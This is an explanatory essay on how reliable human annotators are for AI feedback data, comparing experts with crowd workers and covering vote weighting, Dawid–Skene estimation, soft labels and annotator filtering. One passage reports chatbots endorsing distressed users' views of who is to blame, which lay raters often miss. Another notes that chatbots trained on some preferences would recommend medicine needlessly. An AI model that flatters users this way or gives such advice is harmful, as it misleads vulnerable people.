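*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) makes the classic case for non-expert annotators. Ten Mechanical Turk workers labelled each item in five language tasks that experts had already labelled. In one task, people scored 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for each of six emotions. The table shows how closely different people's scores correlated with the average of five experts.

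| Emotion | One expert | One worker | Average of ten workers | Workers needed to match an expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anger | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 2 |
| Joy | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | more than 10 |
| All six emotions | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 4 |

A single worker was less reliable than an expert, but four workers together matched an expert on average. Fear was the only emotion on which ten workers together fell short of an expert. If we extend the trend with the usual formula for averaging, about 15 workers would have been enough for fear.

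The other tasks gave similar results. When workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, the majority label from ten workers matched the expert label 89.7 percent of the time, while experts agreed with each other 91 to 96 percent of the time. Workers also chose which of three meanings "president" had in 177 passages. Their majority label differed from the expert label once, and the expert label was wrong in that case.

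These tasks require little more than a good command of the language, but poetry was harder for the crowd. In *PO-EMO* (2020), a study of the emotions that poems evoke, the combined labels of ten crowd workers agreed with the experts' labels at a kappa of only 0.24, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.70. Agreement was still rising as the researchers added workers, so a larger crowd would probably have done better. The experts had also received more training and supervision than the crowd workers.

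### What pooling can't fix

Averaging reduces noise but not bias, so it works only if non-experts don't all make the same mistake. Suppose an expert's scores have no bias and a typical error of one point, while a non-expert's have a typical error of two points. The average of four non-experts is then as accurate as one expert, because 2²/4 = 1. Now suppose the non-experts also share a bias of one point. The expected squared error of their average is

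1² + 2²/n,

which stays above the expert's 1 however many people the developer hires.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, found what looks like a shared bias in translation. Crowd workers and professional translators used the same 0-to-6 scale to score ten translations of the same news texts, some by machines and some by humans, in each of two language pairs. One crowd worker and three professionals scored each segment, usually a sentence.

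| Version | Crowd score (rank) | Professional score (rank) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English to German, top human translation | 5.31 (1st) | 5.16 (1st) |
| English to German, human paraphrase | 5.04 (5th) | 4.32 (3rd) |
| English to German, top machine | 5.11 (3rd) | 3.95 (4th) |
| Chinese to English, one human translation | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) |
| Chinese to English, another human translation | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) |
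| Chinese to English, the crowd's favourite machine | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) |

Linguists produced the paraphrase by rewording an existing translation as much as they could. Professionals scored it 0.37 points above the top machine system, but the crowd scored it 0.07 points below. Noise can't easily explain the disagreement, because the scores were averaged over 1,418 segments. Even if a single crowd score was typically off by a full point, the difference between two averages would be off by only about 0.04 points. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the original.

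Professional translators could themselves be biased towards the way translators write. But a separate group of professionals, who marked specific errors instead of giving a general score, also ranked every human translation above every machine translation.

When few people judge each item, it is harder to tell random error from something the annotators consistently miss. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) examined chatbot replies to people in distress for endorsement, where the chatbot agrees with a user's view of what caused a problem or who is to blame. Two annotators with clinical training both found endorsement in 30 cases. A majority vote of about three lay raters per case found it in only 18 of those (60 percent).

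Lay people may tend to overlook endorsement, but noise could produce the same figure. If each rater had a 57 percent chance of noticing any given case, a majority of three would notice it 60 percent of the time, and a larger group would do better. The trained annotators' judgments are also an unreliable standard, since their kappa for endorsement was only 0.40.

Lay raters found different styles of reply about equally helpful. Replies in the style of a friend contained more endorsement than those in the style of a therapist, but scored 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness, compared with 2.78. A reward model fitted to these ratings would do little to discourage endorsement.

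### When experts and users have different standards

People can disagree with experts without being wrong. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts judged the empathy in 200 conversations, using 21 questions from four questionnaires. The median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the experts' median score and the crowd's. Crowd workers gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of the 21 questions, so adding more workers wouldn't make the two groups agree.

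For nine of the questions, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. Crowd workers agreed with them more than experts did on six of the nine, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues caution that crowd workers and support-seekers may both have been too generous. But if a developer wants to know whether a reply makes someone feel understood, that person's own rating seems a better standard than an expert's.

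Experts and ordinary readers can also prefer different writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 people from graduate writing programmes and 516 other college-educated readers compared pairs of short passages in the styles of 50 well-known authors. A person had written one passage in each pair and an AI model the other, and readers didn't know which was which. The table shows how often each group chose the AI's passage for its quality.

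| | Trained writers | General readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI given instructions and examples | 27% | 57% |
| AI fine-tuned on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

(The top row follows from the odds ratios that the researchers report.)

Trained writers and general readers reached opposite conclusions when the AI had only instructions and examples. Agreement within each group, measured by kappa, was 0.41 for trained writers and only 0.08 for general readers. Averaging the judgments of hundreds of general readers would remove most of that noise and reliably measure what they like, but it wouldn't estimate the trained writers' verdict.

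In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion study with the same 28 writers and 131 lay judges, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) looked at the reasons people gave for their judgments. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and how easy a passage was to follow, while the writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and characters' inner lives. The 28 writers had also written the human passages. None of them judged their own, but they may also have favoured habits they shared with each other.

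People's preferences about medical advice can rest on a mistaken expectation. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) describes a study in urban India that compared two chatbots, one of which declined to prescribe medication. Participants with more education tended to prefer that chatbot, while those with less education tended to prefer the other, a difference of 0.78 standard deviations. Many participants found the refusal unhelpful because they expected any medical consultation to end in treatment. Training a chatbot on these participants' choices would teach it to recommend medicine whether or not the patient needed it.

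### Experts and crowd workers in feedback datasets

MultiPref is unusual because two crowd workers and two experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs of chatbot responses. An expert here is someone with a graduate degree in a relevant field (*ResponseRank*, 2025). *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the two groups on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The groups gave different answers on 23.6 percent of these pairs, counting a tie as an answer, and favoured opposite responses on 9.2 percent.

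That looks like a substantial effect of expertise, but noise alone could produce it. Suppose all four annotators are equally skilled, never call a tie, and each pick the better response with probability *p*. If each pair of annotators is unanimous, the chance that the two pairs favour opposite responses is

2p²(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)².

When *p* is 0.8, this comes to 11 percent, slightly more than Jha found. A fairer test would regroup the annotators, with one expert and one crowd worker in each group, and check whether opposite verdicts became less common.

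Other results suggest that the groups do differ a little. When Jha ranked six models by each group's choices, a model's win rate typically differed by 1.9 points between the groups. Each model appears in roughly 3,500 comparisons, so noise would produce a difference of about one point. Three AI judges also agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by 2 to 4 points overall and by 4 to 7 points where the judge's answer didn't depend on the order of the responses. If the groups were interchangeable, the judges would agree with both equally often. But this doesn't show which group was right, or whether the experts had different standards or were just noisier.

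The ranking of the six models was the same for both groups. Jha estimates that changing the annotators would alter the order 28 percent of the time with six models, and 86 percent of the time with ten models spread over the same range, because the gaps between models would be smaller. The choice of annotators therefore matters most to developers who compare many similar models or train on individual labels.

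Experts in MultiPref also disagreed with each other on half of all pairs. Expertise may not help much when an item is ambiguous. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), subject experts agreed on 93 percent of texts that several language models had labelled the same way, but on only 60 percent of texts the models had labelled differently. Agreement among non-experts fell by a similar amount.

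NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset seems to offer another test, because its annotators needed different qualifications for different subjects.

| Subset | Requirement | Weighted kappa after filtering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General | No specialist qualification | 0.896 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | Relevant degree | 0.894 |
| Code | Work experience in software engineering | 0.897 |
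| Multilingual | Fluency in the language | 0.857 |

The first three figures are almost identical, but they don't show whether specialists are more reliable, because even random labels can reach a kappa of nearly 0.9 after NVIDIA's filtering. Annotators in one group could have disagreed with each other far more than those in another before filtering and still have ended up with the same kappa. The kappas before filtering and the share of pairs dropped from each subset would be more informative.

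Even raw kappas wouldn't show what the qualification adds, because each group judged different material. If software engineers agreed on difficult code as often as generalists agreed on everyday requests, that might reflect considerable skill. To measure the qualification's effect, NVIDIA would need to have generalists judge some of the specialists' pairs, preferably ones with a known right answer.

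### Training, pay and instructions

Developers can also try to make their existing annotators more reliable by training them, but Kumar and colleagues conclude that training doesn't close the gap with experts. For one of their questionnaires, crowd workers had an hour of training but still agreed with the experts less (0.51) than the experts agreed with each other (0.74 to 0.84) about whether a reply explored the other person's feelings.

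When judging whether a reply expressed warmth or concern, the trained workers agreed more closely with the experts' median score (kappa 0.70) than the experts agreed with each other (0.35 to 0.56). The median kappa with experts was 0.51 for the three questions that trained workers answered and about 0.26 for the other 18. The questions and scales differed, so this is only a hint that an hour of training helps.

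Even among experts, agreement seems to depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the same questionnaire, experts had a median kappa of 0.76 on whether a reply tried to explore someone's feelings, but only 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of them. Annotators can judge the first by looking for a question mark, but they have to guess what the writer understood to judge the second. A developer may therefore improve reliability more by rewriting a vague criterion than by hiring better-qualified annotators.

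Simplifying the task can especially help less skilled workers. In *Towards Filling the Gap in Conversational Search* (2023), Mechanical Turk workers with a "masters" qualification agreed with each other more than Prolific workers did, and regular Mechanical Turk workers agreed least. When the researchers asked Mechanical Turk workers to annotate single sentences instead of whole paragraphs, agreement rose sharply and the gap between regular workers and masters narrowed. Their agreement with expert annotations changed much less, so some of the extra agreement among workers probably came from the simpler format rather than better judgment.

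There is less evidence on pay and time pressure. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers. Their median wage was $15 an hour, and 87 percent said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time said it was often too short to do the work accurately.

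These are workers' own reports, and people with complaints may have been more likely to take part. The reports make it plausible that working conditions lower label quality, but they don't show by how much. Snow and colleagues got good combined labels while paying only $2 for 7,000 emotion scores, but they didn't test whether higher pay would have improved the labels. An experiment could randomly assign annotators to different wages and time limits, then compare their accuracy on questions with known answers.

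### Differences between groups of people

Even annotators with the same training and enough time may disagree because of their backgrounds or politics. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five responses to prompts about gender and scored each from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The responses came from a model without safety training, so many were likely to be objectionable.

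| Group | Compared with | Difference in ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men | Women | 18% lower for toxicity, 21% lower for stereotypical bias |
| Conservatives | Liberals | 27% higher for emotional awareness |
| Black participants | White participants | 44% higher for emotional awareness, 58% higher for sensitivity |
| People aged 51–60 | People aged 18–30 | 41% lower for helpfulness |

These percentages come from a statistical model of the odds that someone gives a higher score, so they are probably differences in odds, not in scores. If a woman had a 50 percent chance of scoring a response above a certain level of toxicity, a man with odds 18 percent lower would have a 45 percent chance. That gap would shift an average over thousands of ratings, but it is little help in predicting how a particular man will rate a response.

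People also disagreed a great deal within each group. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A developer who hired equal numbers of men and women would balance one difference between groups, but most of the disagreement would remain. (Traits such as age and politics also failed to predict which PluriHarms annotators were inconsistent.)

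Ali and colleagues trained seven models on feedback from different groups to see whether these differences carry over into a model's behaviour. They used direct preference optimization, which makes preferred responses more probable than rejected ones without a separate reward model. An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the trained models' responses. Training on women's feedback produced toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher with liberals' feedback than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White participants' feedback than with Black participants'.

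These results don't show that liberal or White annotators are better judges of emotional awareness, because the standard reflected in GPT-4o-mini's scores may be closer to some groups' than to others'. The researchers found that its scores agreed with those of human experts 85 percent of the time, but the experts' standard may also be closer to some groups' than to others'.

How the researchers prepared the ratings made a bigger difference than whose ratings they used. The table shows how much each version of the data reduced toxicity compared with an untrained model.

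| What varied | Version | Reduction in toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | Five points | 0.242 |
| | Three points | 0.225 |
| | Two points | 0.198 |
| Handling of disagreement | Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| | Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| | Majority vote | 0.158 |
| | First person's rating only | 0.146 |
| | Only responses on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

The five-point scale worked 22 percent better than the two-point scale. However, everyone had rated on five points, and the researchers created the two-point version afterwards by merging categories and discarding neutral ratings. The result shows that merging categories loses useful information, but not how well people would do if they had only two options.

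Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement is a useful signal, but the methods also differed in how much data they provided. With 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses, keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many examples as keeping one label per response. Requiring full agreement left the least data, because raters disagreed on about 85 percent of responses.

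The comparison between averaging and majority voting is more convincing, because both give each response a single label. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, and clearly better than majority voting. If three people score a response 1, 1 and 5 for toxicity, the majority label is 1, the same as if all three had scored it 1. The average rounds to 2, so the person who found the response highly toxic still has some influence on the model.

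## How to weight feedback by its reliability

Averaging gives every annotator equal weight, which works well if they are equally reliable. But a housing lawyer who checks each citation should get more weight than someone who skims. When annotators' errors are independent, one simple rule gives the best weights for scores and another for choices.

### Weights for scores

Suppose two people score the same response and neither is biased. The first person's errors have a variance of 1 and the second's a variance of 4. If the developer gives the first score a weight of *w* and the second a weight of 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined score is

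w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 4.

The combined variance is smallest where its slope, 2w − 8(1 − w), equals zero, which happens at w = 0.8. The first person's score should therefore count four times as much as the second's, which makes the combined variance 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. In general, each score's weight should be proportional to one over its error variance.

A plain average of the two scores has a variance of 1.25, while the first score alone has a variance of 1, so the developer would do better to drop the second score than to give it equal weight. Even with the right weight, adding the second score reduces the variance by only 20 percent.

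The rule accounts for noise but not bias. A developer who estimates each group's error from how closely its members agree would give the skimmers in the earlier example (variance 0.2) five times the weight of the checkers (variance 1). The combined score for the landlord letter would then be 3.8, which is further from its true quality of 2 than the plain average of 3.1.

### Weights for votes

When people choose between two responses, the weight depends on how often each person is right. If that probability is *p*, the best weight is

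ln(p / (1 − p)),

the logarithm of the odds that the person is right. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer mistakes if errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand.

| Accuracy | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 95% | 2.94 |

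One annotator who is right 80 percent of the time outweighs three who are right 60 percent of the time (log-odds of 1.39 against a total of 1.22), but not four. Suppose the 80 percent annotator picks response A and the other three pick B. If A is better, the probability of these votes is 0.8 × 0.4³ = 0.051. If B is better, it is 0.2 × 0.6³ = 0.043. A therefore has a 54 percent chance of being the better response.

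With these four people, the developer should always follow the best annotator, which gives the right answer in 80 percent of cases. A plain majority, with a coin toss for ties, would be right in 72 percent. The developer can still use the other three votes to judge how confident to be. If all four people pick A, the probability that A is better rises to 93 percent.

Someone who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B. Someone who has answered all five test questions correctly gets an infinite weight, which is absurd. For records this short, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the observed accuracy minus one half. The 80 percent annotator then has a weight of 0.3 and exactly ties with the three others. But this rule gives a real expert too little weight. Another remedy is to add one right and one wrong answer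 to everybody's record, which turns five out of five into six out of seven and gives a weight of 1.8.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a correct choice equal β times the quality gap, so on any given pair the rule gives an annotator with a β of 2 twice the weight of one with a β of 1.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Developers rarely know how often each annotator is right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate error rates when the true answers are unknown. Dawid and Skene worked with patient records, but their method applies to any labels.

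Suppose annotators X, Y and Z each judge the same 100 pairs of responses. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that each person has one accuracy for all pairs and that either response is equally likely to be better. The method then has four steps:

1. Take the majority choice as the answer. X disagreed alone on 12 pairs and so matches the majority on 88. Y matches it on 86 and Z on 70.
2. Treat these figures as accuracies, and calculate how likely the majority is to be right. Where X disagrees alone, the odds in favour of Y and Z are (86/14) × (70/30) ÷ (88/12) = 1.95, or a probability of 66 percent.
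3. Recalculate each person's accuracy from these probabilities. On each pair where X disagreed alone, X now gets credit for 34 percent of a correct answer instead of none.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

| Who disagrees | Pairs | Majority is right, first round | Majority is right, final round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 44 | 99% | 98% |
| Z alone | 30 | 95% | 96% |
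| Y alone | 14 | 74% | 77% |
| X alone | 12 | 66% | 40% |

The final accuracy estimates are 90 percent for X, 80 percent for Y and 60 percent for Z. On the 12 pairs where X disagreed with both Y and Z, X is now more likely to be right, so the developer reverses the majority's verdict.

All the information comes from who agrees with whom. X and Y agree on 74 percent of pairs, X and Z on 58 percent, and Y and Z on 56 percent. If errors are independent, the agreement rate *A* between X and Y satisfies

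2A − 1 = (2p_X − 1)(2p_Y − 1),

and the same holds for the other two pairs of annotators. Three agreement rates are enough to solve for three accuracies.

The estimates are also sensitive to small changes in the counts. X scores well above Y only because X agrees with Z on two more pairs than Y does. If the four counts in the table had been 46, 28, 12 and 14, the estimated accuracy would be 81 percent for X and 89 percent for Y. So 100 shared judgments aren't enough to tell which of two good annotators is better, though they do show that Z is worse than both.

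The full Dawid–Skene model gives each annotator a table of how often they choose each label for each true answer, which can reveal habits such as calling too many ties. With three labels, it needs six numbers per person instead of one, and *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) says it often overfits small datasets. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* reports that the usual fitting procedure often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in the original 1979 paper. If someone's table gives their chosen label a probability of 0 for a possible true answer, the model rules out that answer, however many others choose it.

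### When the estimates are wrong

Annotators who have labelled very little can look unreliable by chance. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the full model to MultiPref's 227 annotators. Most had reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8. The few who scored below 0.4 were mainly people who had judged too few pairs for a stable estimate.

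Simpler methods, which score people by how often they match the consensus, work poorly when each item has few votes. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators casting three, five or seven votes per item. With three votes, even annotators programmed to be adversarial received nearly the maximum weight, because each person's vote is a third of the consensus it is compared with. Dawid–Skene was six to seven percentage points more accurate than a plain majority, but the simulated annotators made independent errors, which is the best case for Dawid–Skene.

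Dawid–Skene can also do worse than a majority vote. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares two situations. When a few experts work among many people who answer at random, the experts are outvoted in a majority vote, but Dawid–Skene identifies them. When workers are expert in only one type of item, Dawid–Skene gives them most of the weight on the other type too, and gets those items wrong. A lawyer who is excellent on tenancy law but careless about arithmetic could cause the same error.

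Shared errors are the most serious problem. If eight of ten annotators copy a chatbot's wrong total, as in the earlier example, the method will rate those eight as almost perfect and the two who worked out 44 percent as unreliable. More data will only make these wrong estimates look more certain. A developer can guard against this by including some questions with known answers, provided the questions are hard enough for the chatbot to get wrong.

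### Soft labels

Once a developer has an estimate of how reliable a label is, the training formula has to use it. In ordinary training, a pair that split five annotators three to two looks the same as a unanimous one. A soft label keeps the difference by recording the share of people who preferred the first response, or the estimated probability that it is better. If *z* is that share and Δ is the reward model's score for the first response minus its score for the second, training minimises

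−z × ln σ(Δ) − (1 − z) × ln σ(−Δ),

where σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−Δ) is the Bradley–Terry probability.

| Label | z | Best gap Δ for this pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tie | 0.5 | 0 |
| Three votes to two | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Three votes to one | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Unanimous | 1 | No limit |

When five people compare two responses and split three to two, rounding the label up to 1 teaches the model to be certain about a choice that divided them, because a larger gap between the two responses' scores always fits a label of 1 better. Training on each vote as a separate example has the same effect as a soft label of 0.6, except that it gives the pair five times the weight.

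The same formula can use an annotator's judgment that one response is "slightly better" if the developer assigns those words a share of people who would prefer that response. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024; published at ICML 2025) suggests telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75 percent of people would prefer the response. The paper notes that Meta collected four levels of preference for Llama 3, then treated the top two as equal and discarded the rest.

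Researchers trained small reward models on labels of varying detail and tested them on RewardBench, a 2024 test in which a reward model must pick the better of two responses.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better or worse | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| With ties | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

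Most of the gain came from adding the tie. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, all the versions were within about half a point of each other.

However, these labels came from a larger reward model, not from people. The model supplied a probability for each pair, and the researchers converted it into two, three or five levels in a way that was right on average. Real annotators' labels may not be right on average. Annotators from two of NVIDIA's suppliers used the same scale very differently, so the same words could stand for quite different shares of people preferring a response.

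A second experiment kept the number of examples fixed and varied the proportion of ties. A moderate share of ties raised accuracy on held-out pairs by one to two points. The effect on RewardBench was inconsistent. Gemma gained 1.7 points when a quarter of the examples were ties but lost half a point when half were. Training only on ties failed completely, since a model can fit them all by giving every response the same score. These figures understate the practical benefit of using ties, because a developer who can't use them usually discards them and has fewer examples.

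### Preference strength as a multiplier

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used strength in a different way. They multiplied each pair's loss by *m*, the strength of the preference from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better):

−m × ln σ(Δ).

This is like including a "much better" pair three times. They compared it with an earlier method from Meta that puts *m* inside the formula, −ln σ(Δ − m), which pushes the model towards a larger gap for stronger preferences. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for reward models built on Llama 3.1 70B.

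| Use of strength | Trained from scratch | Started from a ratings model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain Bradley–Terry) | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| As a margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| As a multiplier | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The ratings model alone scored 93.0 percent, so only the multiplier improved on the model it started from. After one more adjustment, the best version reached 94.1 percent and led the RewardBench leaderboard on October 1, 2024. These scores are now dated, but this remains one of the few comparisons of the formulas on the same human judgments.

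The multiplier probably works because strong preferences tend to be more reliable, so weighting by strength roughly approximates weighting by log-odds. Compared with plain Bradley–Terry, the multiplier raised accuracy by 3.2 points on hard chat questions and 2.7 on safety, but lowered it by 1.9 on reasoning. When Wang and colleagues used the same three formulas to train chatbots directly, without a reward model, the chatbots scored almost the same (52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 percent) on Arena-Hard, a test in which an AI judge compares answers to difficult requests.

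### Putting estimated reliability into training

Huang and colleagues combined several of these ideas by using Dawid–Skene to decide which response was better, dropping the pairs it classified as ties, and giving more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. The weighting was mild, with an evenly split pair counting 0.5, a three-to-one split among equally reliable annotators about 0.59, and a unanimous pair 0.88. A harsher version, which gave evenly split pairs no weight, did no better than ordinary training on another test, AlpacaEval 2.

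| Training of Llama 3 8B on MultiPref | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 43.7% |
| Without the pairs annotators felt least confident about | 45.2% |
| Estimated answers, equal weights | 45.4% |
| Estimated answers and agreement weights | 46.6% |

Dropping the least confident pairs achieved about half of the total gain without modeling anyone's reliability. The differences between the last three rows are also small for this test, since Wang and colleagues report a margin of error of about 2.7 points on their own scores near 50 percent.

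The results on HelpSteer2 also raise doubt about where the gain comes from. The public data don't identify annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each of the six positions in the list of labels as if it were one person, although about 1,000 people had worked on the dataset. Scores still rose in all six Arena-Hard comparisons on HelpSteer2, compared with four of six on MultiPref, where the researchers knew who had given each label. They argue that the positions differ systematically and so contain useful information. A simpler explanation is that the method helps mainly by removing disputed pairs. It classed 32 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs as ties, while ordinary averaging classed 12 percent that way.

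### A separate β for each channel

Weights matter most when a developer combines types of feedback. If all the feedback comes from comparisons, a wrong weight β mostly stretches or shrinks the reward scale. If the developer adds demonstrations, the ratio between the two βs determines how many demonstrations it takes to outweigh a comparison.

Suppose the developer wants to know whether a person values warm letters one point more than curt ones, or one point less. The person has written three curt letters but picked the warm letter in two comparisons. For simplicity, assume that each time, even when writing, the person chose between one warm and one curt letter.

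| β for demonstrations | β for comparisons | Log-odds for warmth | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | −3 + 2 = −1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 + 4 = 2.5 | 92% |

The same five pieces of feedback support opposite conclusions. The second row is closer to the truth if it is hard to write a warm letter but easy to pick one out.

Ghosal and colleagues fitted β using known rewards, but they point out that a developer could also estimate it from ordinary feedback by averaging over the rewards a person might have. Their proofs show why they advise developers to assume a low β when unsure. If a person never errs, the true reward fits the feedback as well as any other, whatever β the developer assumes. If the person makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. A developer who assumes too high a β will therefore infer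 a very distorted reward to explain a single mistake.

### Who loses weight

Suppose four in five annotators always prefer warm letters, one in five always prefers blunt ones, and nobody makes a mistake. Dawid–Skene will still estimate that the minority are almost always wrong and give them negative weights. If only people from the minority judge a new pair and they all choose the blunt letter, the method will label the warm one as better. A soft label would have recorded the original four-to-one split as 0.8.

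Filtering annotators by agreement makes sense if they are supposed to apply the developer's own standard, but it is much harder to defend if their judgments are meant to show what people in general want. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts two projects from the same year. For InstructGPT, OpenAI filtered workers by agreement. Anthropic banned a few people who gave very poor data but did not otherwise filter by agreement, hoping that a large and varied dataset would be worth about as much as a smaller, more thoroughly checked one.

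A developer could instead weight people by how consistent they are with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues tested how this would affect judgments of harm in PluriHarms. They split annotators at the median of inconsistency within themes, and the more consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. The researchers then simulated five-person panels and called a prompt harmful if most members scored it above 50.

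The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label on 18.6 percent of prompts, but its appendix suggests the figure is about 11 percent. Compared with panels drawn from the whole group, panels drawn only from the more consistent half gave a different label on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11. The reported figure is close to the two counts added together (28 of 150, or 18.7 percent), although only the 17 correspond to removing inconsistent annotators.

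Even 11 percent is a lot for a step that looks like routine cleaning, but flips are unusually likely in PluriHarms. Li and colleagues aimed to draw 64 percent of its prompts from the middle of the harm range, where a modest shift in scores can move a prompt across the threshold. If 55 percent of people would call a prompt harmful, the majority of a random panel of five will disagree with them 41 percent of the time.

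The flips don't show which labels were right. The consistent half may have read more carefully, or they may just hold stricter views, in which case filtering replaces a mixed group with a strict one. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by these measures would improve a reward model.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator to estimate that person's consistency. If someone gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats, the margin of error is about 18 points, so their true rate could be from about 62 to 98 percent. That is enough to identify a person who clicks at random, but too imprecise for finely graded weights.

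### Repeat labels, new items or another channel

A developer with money left can buy more labels for the same responses, label new responses, or pay for a different kind of feedback. An invented example shows how cost and error interact. All its inputs are assumed:

- The developer wants to know the average quality of a chatbot's letters to landlords, and already has one rating for each of 500 letters.
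- The letters' true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point.
- A rating costs $1, and its noise has a standard deviation of 1 point.
- A new letter costs another $1 to generate and prepare.
- For $10, a housing lawyer corrects a letter. The correction gives a score with no bias and a standard deviation of 0.5 points.
- The remaining budget is $1,000.

If the developer buys edits, the lawyer corrects 100 of the letters that already have ratings. The developer then calculates how much higher the ratings are than the edit-based scores, on average, for those 100 letters and subtracts that difference from the overall average rating.

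| Purchase | Typical error, ratings unbiased | Typical error, ratings 0.3 points too high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 repeat ratings | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 500 new letters, rated once each | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 100 edits | 0.11 | 0.11 |

If the ratings have no shared bias, new letters are the best purchase and edits are by far the worst. Edits become the best purchase once that bias exceeds about 0.1 points, which could easily happen if raters skim past wrong totals. More ratings can't reveal the bias, and a small trial with the lawyer would measure it too imprecisely to settle which purchase is best. Twenty edits would cost $200 and measure the bias with a typical error of 0.25 points, almost as large as the bias itself.

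Repeat ratings rank second here because the developer wants an average. They would be the best use of the money for a test set that needed an accurate score for every letter, because they cut the typical noise in each of the 500 scores from 1 point to 0.58.

For averages, the best number of ratings per response is

√(E × cost of a new response / (T × cost of a rating)),

where T is the variance in true quality and E is the variance of the noise. In the example this comes to 1. In Broukhim and colleagues' data, only 24 percent of the variation in scores came from differences between responses, so E was about three times T. If a new response and a rating cost the same, the formula then gives 1.8, or about two ratings per response. If each response were a $200 expert answer and each rating cost $10, it would give about eight.
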